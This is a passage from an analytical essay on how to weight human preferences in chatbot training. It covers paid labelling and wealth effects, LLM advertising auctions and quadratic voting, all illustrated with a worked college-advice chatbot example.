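Payments made almost no difference to how often the chatbot favoured the preferred response, but they changed which pairs it got right. It did better on important and substantive differences and 11 points worse on style. That's a good trade for a developer who cares more about medical errors than about polish. But the size of the gain is very uncertain. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures, and the advantage on the two weighted measures ranged from 2 to 28 points when they varied how closely training held the chatbot to its starting point.

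The labels have weaknesses too. Labellers didn't have to pay the prices they gave, and only one labeller priced each comparison in the training data. On a separate set of shared examples, labellers agreed about 67 per cent of the time. They could earn bonuses for agreeing with one another, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say. Whitfill and Slocum also asked for some values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money, and pooled both kinds to get a larger sample. The labellers were also pricing answers to other people's questions, so a price reflects what they thought a good answer was worth, not what they personally stood to gain.

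All of this is tolerable if the purpose is to learn one developer's priorities, as Whitfill and Slocum intend. The developer trades money for better answers at the same rate on every prompt, so that rate cancels out when the developer compares prompts. When the payments come from people with different incomes, the rate varies from person to person and no longer cancels out.

### What a dollar is worth

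The marginal utility of money is the extra well-being a person gets from one more dollar. It generally falls as income rises, since a rich person has already bought the things they needed most. For small sums, the most a person will pay for something is roughly

$$\text{willingness to pay} = \frac{\text{gain in utility}}{\text{marginal utility of money}}$$

A low offer may therefore mean that someone wants a thing only slightly, or that they need the money for something else.

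In the college-advice chatbot example, a dollar might matter five times as much to a poorer student as to a richer one.

| | Each of the 80 richer students | Each of the 20 poorer students |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the grant question, in units of utility | 1 | 10 |
| Value of a dollar, in the same units | 1 | 5 |
| Most the student would pay | $1 | $2 |
| Total for the group | $80 against mentioning the grant | $40 in favour |

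Mentioning the grant did 200 units of good and 80 units of harm in utility, but the payments total $80 for leaving it out and only $40 for mentioning it. If the developer fits scores to everyone's payments with the squared-error loss, leaving the grant out scores $0.40 higher, which is the average net payment across the 100 students.

A factor of five is realistic on survey estimates of how fast the value of money falls as income rises. *The Marginal Utility of Income* used six surveys of happiness, which together covered more than 50 countries, to estimate the elasticity $\varepsilon$, the percentage fall in marginal utility when income rises by 1 per cent. It put $\varepsilon$ between 1.19 and 1.34. A dollar is worth $(y_{\text{rich}}/y_{\text{poor}})^{\varepsilon}$ times as much to the poorer person, where $y$ is income, so a factor of five means the richer person earns 3.3 to 3.9 times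 as much. An example is $133,000 to $155,000 a year against $40,000, which is an ordinary gap between American families. The result in the example flips when a dollar matters more than 2.5 times as much to the poorer students, which on these estimates happens once the richer families earn about twice as much.

The poorer students still do better with payments than with a simple vote, because they put up a third of the money but have only 20 per cent of the votes. They would do better with a vote only if a dollar mattered more than ten times as much to them as to the richer students, because each poorer student would then offer less than $1.

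### Is that a bias?

Legal scholars and economists have argued about the same problem in government. Cost-benefit analysis commonly subtracts what opponents would pay to avoid a policy from what supporters would pay to have it, and recommends the policy if the result is positive. Liscow (2018), in *Is Efficiency Biased?*, argues that this puts "a heavy thumb on the scale in favor of the rich". Wealthier people tend to be willing to pay more for public goods and legal entitlements, as a review of the article in the online journal Jotwell explains. *Cost benefit analysis and distributional weights* notes that if the value placed on reducing a risk of death depends on what people would pay to avoid it, the analysis will recommend putting hazardous sites in poorer neighbourhoods, even if the residents get no compensation.

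Using one average value for everybody avoids that conclusion but can hurt poor people in another way. If a regulator uses the average to set a mandatory product safety standard, poorer consumers may have to spend more on safety than they would like. When people pay for their own benefits, a low willingness to pay is a good reason not to make them buy something. This defence of unadjusted payments doesn't apply to the chatbot's users, because they aren't buying the grant information individually.

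The usual defence of adding up payments is that the winners could compensate the losers. The richer students would pay $80 to keep the grant out of the chatbot's answers. If they gave this money to the poorer students, each would get $4, twice what they would have paid for the information, and so would be better off than if the chatbot had mentioned the grant. But users whose preferences lose out in training aren't compensated. Liscow accepts efficient policies when the poor are compensated for their smaller share, or when the policies systematically benefit rich and poor equally, and training on unadjusted payments meets neither condition.

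Liscow's critics raise a valid objection about how to identify bias. In Jotwell's summary, a rule is rich-biased if willingness to pay for it rises with income. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* objects that such tests draw an arbitrary line and ignore who funds public projects. Mentioning the grant would easily pass the income test, since poorer students would pay for it and richer students would pay to avoid it. Yet the payments would still understate its value to the poorer students by a factor of five. A developer therefore can't rule out a wealth effect just by checking that poor annotators offer more than rich ones.

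### Taking the wealth out of the payments

Suppose the developer also asks whether the chatbot should criticise draft essays bluntly. As before, each richer student has 9 units at stake and each poorer student has 10. A richer student would pay $9 to get their way, and a poorer student would pay $2. The developer could then adjust the payments on the grant in several ways.

| Adjustment | Against the grant | For the grant |
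|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 |
| Divide by each person's standard deviation | 12.5 | 20 |
| Give everyone a budget of 100 tokens | 800 | 1,000 |
| Multiply by the value of a dollar to each person | 80 | 200 |
| Divide by the price of a reference improvement | 80 | 200 |

Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the payments vary. In the table, this is measured around zero, which gives 6.4 for a richer student and 2 for a poorer one. Dividing by it removes the effect of wealth. If a dollar became twice as valuable to the poorer students, they would halve both payments, their standard deviation would halve, and the result would stay the same.

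But dividing by the standard deviation also removes real differences in how much people care overall. If the richer students had only 1 unit at stake in the essay question instead of 9, they would offer $1 on each question. Every student's payments would then have a scaled value of 1, and the grant would lose by 80 to 20, as in a vote. The poorer students would have ten times as much at stake as the richer students on both questions, but the scaled payments would not show this. Whitfill and Slocum justify the scaling with a proof that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change that person's preferences. This is correct for one person, but when a developer combines many people's preferences, the constants determine how much each person counts, and Harsanyi's theorem does not specify them.

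Equal budgets replace dollars with tokens that people can spend only on these questions, so a rich student has no more reason to part with a token than a poor student does. Whitfill and Slocum suggest payments from a fixed budget as a topic for future work. The figures in the table assume that students divide their tokens in proportion to their stakes, so a richer student spends 10 tokens on the grant and a poorer student spends 50. Dividing tokens this way amounts to range normalisation and has the same drawbacks. Equal budgets also work only if nobody can buy extra tokens.

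Income weights address the cause directly by multiplying each payment by an estimate of what a dollar is worth to the person. The right weights recover the original totals of 200 and 80. Small errors in the weights wouldn't change the result, since the grant wins whenever a poorer student's dollar counts for more than twice as much as a richer student's. This is easier than tailoring each answer to the user's finances, because the developer needs to know the annotators' incomes but not the users'. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that similar weights are now practical for assessing government regulations.

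Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, is more sceptical. A person's choices show how they rank the options, but many different utility functions fit the same ranking, and these imply different values for an extra dollar. Economists have tried to solve this with data on happiness, risk-taking, saving and tax rates, but Hammitt argues that each method needs a strong assumption. Estimates from happiness surveys, such as the range of 1.19 to 1.34, assume that a step from 5 to 6 represents the same gain in well-being as a step from 8 to 9, and that a step represents the same gain for everyone. Hammitt concludes that somebody has to choose the weights by judgment. The choice is also politically contested. The US government issued guidance in 2023 that covered weighting, then revoked it in 2025 and restored older guidance that doesn't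 endorse weighting.

This objection applies equally to unweighted payments. Adding up raw dollars gives everyone the same weight, which assumes a dollar is worth as much to a student who skips meals as to one with a trust fund. If any choice of weights is a judgment, this one is especially hard to defend.

The developer can avoid asking about income by having everyone price the same reference improvement, such as the chatbot spelling their name correctly, and dividing their other payments by that price. If the improvement is worth 1 unit of utility to everybody, a richer student would pay $1 for it and a poorer student $0.20. Dividing $1 by $1 and $2 by $0.20 recovers the original stakes of 1 and 10. According to Hammitt, economists use the same reasoning when they assume that a small gain in life expectancy is worth the same to everyone and infer the value of money from what people would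 pay for it. The method depends on the reference improvement being worth the same to everyone. If a correctly spelled name were worth 3 units to poorer students, they would pay $0.60 for it, their stakes would come out at 3.3 instead of 10, and the grant would lose by 80 to 67.

### Stated and actual payments

People tend to name higher sums when they don't have to pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, define this "hypothetical bias" as the difference between what people say they would pay and what they really would pay. Whitfill and Slocum use stated payments because taking money from labellers would have been difficult, and they cite research that found stated and real payments to be fairly similar.

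*A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found that the median ratio of stated to actual payments across 28 studies was only 1.35, though some ratios were much larger. Other reviews found a larger bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covered 87 studies, found that people overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, which pooled 159 comparisons from 50 papers, found that stated payments were 3.2 times actual payments on average. Extreme overstatements by a few people or in a few studies can raise an average this far above a median, and they could also inflate the total when a developer adds up stated payments.

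If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, the ranking wouldn't change. Dividing each person's payments by their standard deviation also corrects for some people exaggerating more than others, as long as each person exaggerates by the same factor on every question. Exaggeration can distort the result when people exaggerate more on some questions than on others, or when some groups exaggerate more than others and the developer doesn't scale the payments. If the richer students overstate their payments by a factor of 1.35 and the poorer students by 3.2, the totals become $108 against the grant and $128 in favour. The grant wins only because the poorer students' exaggeration happens to offset some of their lack of money. In other cases, exaggeration and differences in wealth could just as easily bias the totals in the same direction.

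Collecting the money would give people a reason to state realistic amounts, but it would also let differences in wealth have their full effect on those amounts. A student who can't spare $2 can still write it on a form if they won't have to pay.

### Auctions for a chatbot's answers

Computer scientists have designed auctions in which bidders, usually advertisers, pay to influence what a language model writes. These auctions explicitly give more influence to those who pay more.

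Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, start from a space set aside for commercial content. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each advertiser supplies its own model and a bid. In the simplest version, the auction averages the models' probabilities $p_i$, weighted by the bids $b_i$:

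$$q = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, p_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

They demonstrated this with a fictitious airline and a fictitious resort in Hawaii. When the airline accounted for the full value of the bids, the advertisement mentioned only the airline. When its share was between 40 and 75 per cent, the text promoted both businesses, and at 25 per cent it mentioned only the resort. The model was worse at combining advertisements for two competing hotels. When their bids were nearly equal, it sometimes mixed up their names and advertised a hotel that didn't exist.

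Dütting and colleagues also describe a version closer to ordinary chatbot training, in which each bidder has a reward function and the model maximises the average of these rewards, weighted by the bids. This weights preference data directly by money. They contrast it with related work on dividing public budgets, which gives every participant equal weight.

If the 100 students had bid $1 or $2 each in the simpler auction, every token would have had a one in three chance of coming from a poorer student's model. A minority with a third of the money would at least get a third of the influence, whereas a majority vote would give it none. But in practice the students wouldn't be bidding. A private lender might well pay to have its loans recommended, while nobody bids on behalf of the grant. Dütting and colleagues charge each bidder according to the lowest bid that would have changed the text in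 its favour, so a lender with no rivals would get its preferred wording for almost nothing.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, give users some protection. Their auction starts from a reference model that provides useful answers, then shifts the probability of each answer $y$ according to its total value to the advertisers:

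$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y)\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability for the answer, $r_i(y)$ is the answer's value to advertiser $i$, and the platform chooses τ. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, but one is worth 3 more to the advertisers combined. That answer becomes 20 times as likely as the other if τ is 1, and 2.7 times as likely if τ is 3. The formula is the standard solution to RLHF with a limit on drift from the reference model, but with the advertisers' combined reward in place of the reward from human feedback. Users' interests affect the result only through the reference model and τ, so their protection depends on how much weight the platform chooses to give them.

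The payments in this auction make it strategyproof, so an advertiser can't gain by misreporting what an answer is worth to it. This doesn't solve the problem of wealth, because even a truthful bid depends on how much money the bidder has.

Payments can also keep people honest without directly giving the rich extra weight. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups that share one model, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. They rescale each group's rewards to have a sum or maximum of 1, and weight them by group size. Each group then pays a charge designed to make truthful reporting its best strategy. A rich group can't simply buy a larger weight. But they assume that money and rescaled reward trade off at the same rate for every group, and a group that hardly notices the charge would have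 less reason to be honest.

More recent designs build advertising further into the answer. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains a model to respond to bids. Before training, the model gave a ginseng advertisement with a bid of 41 no more prominence than a tea advertisement with a bid of 1. Afterwards, it gave higher bidders more prominence and better positions in its answers. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024), the platform lets the text depart from what is most useful to the user if bidders pay enough. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) tries to protect the answer's quality by counting unsponsored content towards total welfare and admitting only advertisements that increase that total.

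OpenAI has kept advertising out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads don't influence the answers and are labelled and shown separately. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, an auction selects ads by relevance as well as bids, and they appear below the response. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ad selection runs separately from the system that writes the replies. A lender can therefore pay to appear below an answer about college costs, but not to have the grant left out of it. Users' money also affects whether they see ads. Subscribers to the more expensive plans see none, while people on the free plan can turn them off only by accepting fewer messages a day.

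## How does quadratic voting work, and what would it do to preference data?

Giving everyone the same number of tokens removes the effect of wealth, but the tokens measure intensity only if people spend them in proportion to how much they care. If one token buys one vote, people have no reason to do that. If a student cares slightly more about essay feedback than about the grant, and thinks a vote is equally likely to change either result, their best choice is to put every token on essay feedback. Ford (2018), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, describes this tactic, known as plumping, in cumulative voting, a rule that companies use to elect their boards. Quadratic voting discourages plumping by requiring more tokens for each additional vote on the same question than for the one before.

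### Why the cost is quadratic

In quadratic voting, $v$ votes cost $v^2$, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The second vote adds 3 to the total, the third adds 5 and the fourth adds 7, so the cost of one more vote rises linearly with the number already bought.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with real money. Suppose a voter would pay $u$ dollars to have their side win, and one extra vote has a chance $p$ of changing the result. Then $v$ votes are worth about $puv$ and cost $v^2$. The voter should keep buying until the next vote costs as much as it is worth:

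$$pu = 2v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{pu}{2}$$

If $p$ is 2 per cent, someone with $100 at stake buys one vote for $1, and someone with $1,000 at stake buys ten votes for $100. If everybody has the same $p$, votes are proportional to stakes, so adding up the votes amounts to adding up the stakes.

Only a quadratic price makes the number of votes people buy proportional to their stakes. If $v$ votes cost $v^a$, a voter with ten times as much at stake buys $10^{1/(a-1)}$ times as many votes. The table applies this formula to the college-advice chatbot, with 80 richer students who each lose 1 unit if it mentions the grant and 20 poorer students who each gain 10. For now, a dollar is worth the same to all of them, and the votes are scaled so that each richer student casts one.

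| Cost of $v$ votes | Votes cast by each poorer student | Against the grant | For the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v^{1.5}$ | 100 | 80 | 2,000 |
| $v^2$ | 10 | 80 | 200 |
| $v^3$ | 3.2 | 80 | 63 |
| One person, one vote | 1 | 80 | 20 |

The cheapest votes give strong preferences too much weight, even though they look best for the poorer students. If $v$ votes cost $v^{1.5}$, one user with 10 units at stake would outvote 20 users with 1 unit each, by 100 votes to 20, and do twice as much harm as good. Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price picks the option with the higher total value for every electorate and every $p$. As the price gets closer to linear, the voter with the strongest preference comes to decide the outcome alone, and as it gets steeper, the result approaches a headcount. Eguia and Xefteris find the same trade-off in large societies with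 unequal wealth, where the balance between headcount and willingness to pay depends only on how fast the cost rises for the first few votes.

### Where the idea came from

Economists first proposed quadratic prices for deciding how much of a shared good to provide, such as the size of a park. According to *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2018), also by Lalley and Weyl, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard made the first such proposal in 1977. In 1980, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser gave the first version of the argument that the price has to be quadratic. Weyl later applied the idea to choices between two options, and Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently proposed a closely related method.

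Posner and Weyl made the political case for quadratic voting in *Voting Squared* (2015). They argue that one person, one vote gives everybody an equal chance to influence the outcome but doesn't give proportional weight to people with stronger interests. They think the usual remedies, such as supermajority rules and rights that judges protect, work badly. In one of their examples, as Marginal Revolution's *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015) recounts it, a minority that cares intensely about legalising gay marriage could buy enough votes to legalise it.

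### What happens in a large electorate

The derivation assumes that all voters have the same chance of changing the result. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* shows that this assumption is false when voters behave strategically, but that the rule still works well in large groups.

In the model, $N$ voters choose between two options. Their stakes are drawn independently from a distribution that everybody knows, but each voter knows only their own stake. Each voter buys the number of votes that is best for them given how the others behave. The expected loss of welfare shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl put the typical rate at $1/N$, so doubling the number of voters roughly halves the loss.

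Voters no longer have equal influence when the average voter favours one side. If most people want a proposal to pass, it almost certainly will, so ordinary voters each buy only a small fraction of a vote, and the total number of votes hardly grows with the size of the electorate. One opponent with an extreme stake can then afford to outvote everyone else, and has a far greater chance of changing the result than an ordinary voter.

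The winning total can't fall much, because many opponents would then find it worthwhile to buy the result. It can't rise much either, because if nobody could overturn the result, nobody would have a reason to buy votes. It settles at a level where only the most extreme opponents are tempted. The chance that the electorate contains one of them falls in proportion to $1/N$, so the wrong side seldom wins. (This happens when a small change in the total can flip the outcome. If the two sides are evenly balanced on average, votes stay close to proportional for everyone.)

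In theory, quadratic voting also works fairly well in small groups. Lalley and Weyl report numerical work by Chandar and Weyl in which it rarely lost more than a few per cent of the achievable welfare, while one person, one vote could lose nearly all of it.

All these results depend on voters having separate interests and working out what their votes are worth. When voters want the same thing and differ only in how much they know, quadratic voting can do worse than linear voting. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a result by Benhaim and colleagues in which this happens because rising prices push better-informed voters towards abstaining. Quadratic voting is therefore a poor way to find out which of two responses gives the right dose of a medicine. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, doubt that the equilibrium analysis would describe real elections. They expect social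 and psychological forces to determine how people vote, which seems plausible when one vote has almost no chance of changing the outcome.

### From money to voice credits

When voters pay with real money, quadratic voting adds up their willingness to pay. Voters have a reason to be honest about what they would pay. But if a dollar matters five times as much to the poorer students, the grant still loses by 80 to 40, as it did when the developer added up payments. Charging each poorer student a fifth of the normal price would restore the grant's 200 to 80 win, but it would require the same contentious estimates as income weights.

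Voice credits avoid this by replacing money with a budget that people can't buy or sell. Lalley and Weyl's 2018 theorem covers voters who each get a large stock of credits to spend over many decisions, so saving a credit for a later vote takes the place of keeping a dollar. The theorem shows that the rule maximises total value measured in credits. Lalley and Weyl say that this is the best outcome for society only if the distribution of credits, such as an equal split, is fair. The theorem doesn't show that a credit is worth the same amount of well-being to everybody.

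In the simplest version, voters have a fixed budget for a single ballot and lose any credits they don't use. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, formalise a version of this for choosing among several options. With a budget of $B$ credits and $v_j$ votes on issue $j$, the constraint is

$$v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_n^2 \le B$$

Suppose a voter has a stake of $u_j$ in issue $j$ and thinks a vote has the same chance $p$ of changing the result on every issue. The last vote on issue $j$ is worth $pu_j$ and costs about $2v_j$ credits. If that bought more value per credit on one issue than on another, the voter would gain by moving credits across, so at the best allocation the ratio $u_j/v_j$ is the same everywhere. Votes are therefore proportional to stakes, and spending the whole budget fixes the proportion:

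$$v_j = \sqrt{B}\,\frac{u_j}{\lVert u\rVert}, \qquad \lVert u\rVert = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_n^2}$$

Geometrically, each ballot is an arrow of length $\sqrt{B}$, and the voter chooses only its direction. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) describes quadratic ballots this way and relates them to other voting rules that measure a ballot's length differently. Approval voting, for instance, limits only the largest entry, so supporting one candidate doesn't reduce the support a voter can give another.

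Equal credits thus rescale people's stakes, much as range normalisation does. Doubling all of one person's stakes leaves their votes unchanged. Doubling everybody's budget only multiplies all the votes by the same factor, which is why *Quadratic Voting* (2026), a guide from the blockchain funding platform Gitcoin, says the size of the budget doesn't matter.

### The result depends on the length of the ballot

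Suppose each student gets 100 credits, and the ballot covers the grant and other issues, such as how bluntly to criticise essays. Each of the 80 richer students has 1 unit at stake in every issue. Each of the 20 poorer students has 10 units at stake in the grant and 1 in every other issue.

With four issues, a richer student casts 5 votes on each, so the 80 richer students cast 400 votes against mentioning the grant. For a poorer student, $\lVert u\rVert$ is $\sqrt{100 + 1 + 1 + 1}$, or about 10.1, so each casts 9.9 votes for mentioning the grant and the group casts 197. Only the richer students' votes change much on longer ballots.

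| Issues on the ballot | Against the grant | For the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 197 |
| 10 | 253 | 192 |
| 25 | 160 | 180 |
| 100 | 80 | 142 |

With one issue on the ballot, everyone spends all their credits on it, so the result is the same as a headcount. The grant starts to win at 19 issues. As the ballot gets longer, the ratio of votes approaches the 200-to-80 ratio of the original stakes.

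As with range normalisation, whoever writes the list of issues can strongly influence the result. A developer can help the grant win by adding small issues that use up the richer students' credits, or help it lose by adding something else that the poorer students badly need. Suppose one of the other 24 issues on the long ballot were whether to mention application-fee waivers, and this also mattered 10 units to each poorer student. Those students would have to split their credits, and the grant would lose by 160 to 134. Adding issues that nobody cares about makes no difference, since nobody would spend credits on them.

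Gitcoin's guide lists this kind of agenda control among the rule's limitations, but Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting is independent of irrelevant alternatives, with or without a fixed budget. The two claims are compatible because the proof's definition of independence assumes that votes on the existing options stay the same when a new one appears. A voter who has already spent a fixed budget can vote on a new option only by taking votes away from the existing ones.

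A developer can at least check how fragile a result is. If votes are proportional to stakes, the developer can delete some issues, rescale each person's remaining votes so that their squares add up to the same total as before, and count again. Deleting 21 of the smaller issues from the 25-issue ballot would reproduce the 400 to 197 defeat. If the winner changes whenever a few issues are removed, the result is weak evidence for either option.

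The formula also assumes that voters think their votes are equally likely to matter on every issue. If they don't, they cast votes in proportion to $p_j u_j$, their stake multiplied by the chance that a vote on that issue matters. Poorer students who thought a vote on the grant had only a tenth of the usual chance of mattering would treat it like any other issue and cast 2 votes each on the 25-issue ballot. The grant would lose by 160 to 40, which would seem to confirm their pessimism.

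Linear credits would sometimes protect the minority better. Each poorer student would put all 100 credits on the grant, giving it 2,000 votes. The richer students care equally about every issue, so they might spread their credits evenly. That would put 2,000 votes against the grant on a four-issue ballot, but only 320 on a 25-issue ballot. However, a user who cared about one issue 1 per cent more than the rest would also put all 100 credits on it, so a slight preference and an urgent need would produce the same linear vote.

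### Unequal tokens

Some online communities apply the square root to voters' tokens, which people own in different amounts. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes a system in which a voter's power is the square root of their holdings, which is meant to stop the wealthy from dominating.

Suppose 100 people hold 10,000 tokens between them, and the richest 20 hold 80 per cent of the tokens, or 400 each. The other 80 people have 25 each. If everyone spends all their tokens on one question, the result is as follows.

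| | The 20 rich | The other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of votes if one token buys one vote | 80% | 20% |
| Quadratic votes per person | 20 | 5 |
| Total quadratic votes | 400 | 400 |
| Share of quadratic votes | 50% | 50% |

The square root reduces a 16-fold advantage per person to a fourfold one. This improves on linear votes, but a fifth of the people still have half the voting power, whereas a headcount would give them a fifth of it.

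A more basic difference between quadratic voting and taking the square root of holdings is that voters who keep their tokens after the vote give up nothing by using them. Their votes therefore show how much they own but not how much they care. Gitcoin's guide nonetheless says that many blockchain organisations use the square root of holdings to get equivalent outcomes. To measure intensity, a voting system has to make voters give something up, and they need roughly equal budgets if it is not to favour the rich.

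### What a developer would need

Applying quadratic voting to preference data would require a ballot, a budget for each person, and a way to convert vote totals into a training signal.

The simplest ballot is a list of candidate principles for a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) provides a model for the rest of the process, from choosing a target population and gathering principles from the public to training a chatbot on them and evaluating it. A developer could add a stage in which each participant gets 100 credits to spend for or against the principles.

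The developer would then have to turn the vote totals into a constitution. Adopting every principle with more votes for than against is easy, but the principles may conflict, for example if "mention any aid the student may qualify for" and "answer only the question asked" both pass. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* raises this problem for constitutions generally, asking whose principles to include and how to resolve conflicts between them. Vote totals could at least rank the principles, so that the one with more net support prevails when two conflict. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest borrowing from established parts of social choice theory, including multi-winner voting, which selects a whole committee, and portioning, which divides a fixed total. Those methods would suit a developer who wants each group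 of participants to get a fair share of the constitution, rather than the same coalition winning every item.

A ballot could also be a batch of ordinary comparisons. Each user might see 25 pairs of responses and spend 100 credits on them, casting more votes on pairs where the difference matters more to them. Training needs a target for each pair, and there are several ways to get one from the votes.

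The developer could weight each choice by its votes and fit Bradley-Terry scores, so that the gap between two responses is the logarithm of the ratio of their votes. Adding one vote to each side, as Cho and colleagues do for their soft labels, keeps a unanimous result from producing an infinite gap. Or the developer could use the average net votes per person as the target gap and minimise the squared error, as Whitfill and Slocum do with payments. A third option is to let each response appear in proportion to its share of the votes. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) gives a formula of this kind, which the blockchain project Optimism used to divide money among projects:

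$$\text{share of project } p = \frac{\sum_i \sqrt{x_{i,p}}}{\sum_i \sum_{q} \sqrt{x_{i,q}}}$$

Here $x_{i,p}$ is the number of tokens that voter $i$ puts on project $p$, and the bottom line adds up the votes for all projects.

The next table applies these methods to the 25-issue ballot. It compares the grant with one of the smaller issues, whether to put deadlines in date order. All 100 students want this change, and it is worth 1 unit to each of them.

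| | Mentioning the grant | Deadlines in date order |
|---|---|---|
| True average gain per student | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Gap from the logarithm of the vote ratio | 0.11 | 5.2 |
| Gap from average net votes | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| How often the chatbot does it, by share of votes | 53% | 100% |

Every method gets the direction right on both issues, but the reward gaps for the grant are far too small compared with those for the date order. Equal budgets shrink the poorer students' tenfold stake to about four and a half times as many votes, and the other side's votes cancel most of those. A developer could reasonably use the totals to decide which response should win, but would be wrong to treat the size of the lead as a measure of benefit. This matters because training often improves some answers at the expense of others.

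The proportional method gives the losing side some influence. On the four-issue ballot, where the grant is defeated, the chatbot would still mention it 33 per cent of the time. That is a sensible compromise if an occasional mention is useful, but it would be absurd to apply the method to a principle such as never revealing a user's private data.

In training, unlike in an election, a developer could also make the probability of a response rise linearly with its average net votes. Every vote would then have the same effect, whoever cast it and however others voted, so the assumption of equal influence would hold by design. But the chatbot would be very indecisive. A student with 100 credits can cast at most 10 votes on an issue, so the probability would have to range from 0 per cent at an average of −10 to 100 per cent at +10. The chatbot would mention the grant 51 per cent of the time, and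 would put deadlines in date order only 59 per cent of the time, even though every student wants it to.

Splitting a large dataset into batches makes votes hard to compare across batches. An annotator whose 25 pairs all differ by a typo and one whose 25 pairs all contain dangerous medical advice will each cast about 2 votes per pair. Once the developer pools the batches, the typos count for as much as the dangerous advice. Assigning pairs at random helps if each batch is large and varied. Alternatively, the developer could put the same reference pair in every batch and divide each person's votes by their votes on that pair, as with payments. This cancels the effect of the rest of the batch, but also the effect of equal budgets. If each student's 1-unit issue served as the reference, the grant would win by 200 to 80 again, and the poorer students would have more influence overall than the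 richer ones.

Finally, voters need a stake in the outcome. A paid labeller who will never use the chatbot has no reason, beyond wanting to do the job well, to save credits for the answers that matter most. Quadratic voting suits users and members of the public better, but it depends on each person having only one account and voting independently.

### Is it fair?

The ethical case against quadratic voting with money is strong when rich and poor want different things. In a variant of the college-advice example, 80 of the users are poor, 20 are rich, and each rich user would lose 2 units from a new policy. A dollar still matters five times as much to the poor.

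| Gain to each poor user | Better for users overall | Majority vote | Quadratic voting with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | Reject | Adopt | Reject |
| Between 0.5 and 2.5 | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| More than 2.5 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |

Majority voting gives the wrong result when the poor hardly care about the outcome, while quadratic voting with money does so when they care a moderate amount. Opinions on the Pell Grant are probably related to wealth, because the grant exists for low-income students. If they were unrelated, the distortion from wealth would cancel out, because each side would include rich and poor in the same proportions.

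The objection from equal standing would remain even if the rule picked the best policy every time. When votes are for sale, a citizen who can't afford one is in much the same position as a citizen who has no vote. Lalley and Weyl concede that using real money may be unjust where wealth is unequal, and they advise against high-stakes political uses without more smaller-scale experiments.

Equal voice credits largely answer this objection. If a poorer student casts 9 votes on the grant and a richer one casts 2, the richer student could have cast 9 too. Lalley and Weyl see this as a kind of trade in which people give up influence on some issues to gain it on others, which one person, one vote doesn't allow.

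The trade can protect a minority with one great need, because its members can give up votes on other issues, but it can't protect a minority that is worse off in every respect. Suppose the poorer students had 10 units at stake in each of the 25 issues and disagreed with the richer students about every one. They would spread their credits evenly, cast 2 votes each on every issue and lose them all by 160 to 40, just as they would lose in a headcount.

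People who care about only one issue do best under quadratic voting. If the twenty users who want the chatbot to preach their creed care about nothing else, they cast 10 votes each and win on the 25-issue ballot by 200 to 160. They win by more than the poorer students do on the grant, because those students also care a little about the other issues. A developer can keep such proposals off the ballot, but that gives even more power to whoever writes the ballot.

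Marginal Revolution objects that formal efficiency is too narrow a standard for political processes, which should do more than register the preferences people already have. For example, if 14 of the 20 students had given up on college and cared no more about the grant than about anything else, the votes for it on the long ballot would fall from 180 to 82, and it would lose. Credits can't correct for what people don't know or no longer hope for. Before the vote, telling participants what the grant is and who can get it would probably help those 14 more than changing how many credits a vote takes.

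Equal-weight annotation also gives some people the kind of power the ballot's author has, because somebody chooses the prompts and hires the annotators. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already sets people's weights implicitly through who enters the labelling pool. Bachmann and colleagues propose that when groups' preferences are to be weighted differently, a democratic body should set the weights, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers. The same council could write the ballot, but it would have to do so before anyone knew how people were likely to vote. A council that had already seen the table of ballot lengths could choose the winner by choosing the length.

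## What happened when people used quadratic voting?

Two experiments have used quadratic voting to decide how an AI system should behave. Other researchers have tried it on ballot propositions and opinion surveys, and lawmakers in Colorado used it for several years to rank spending bills.

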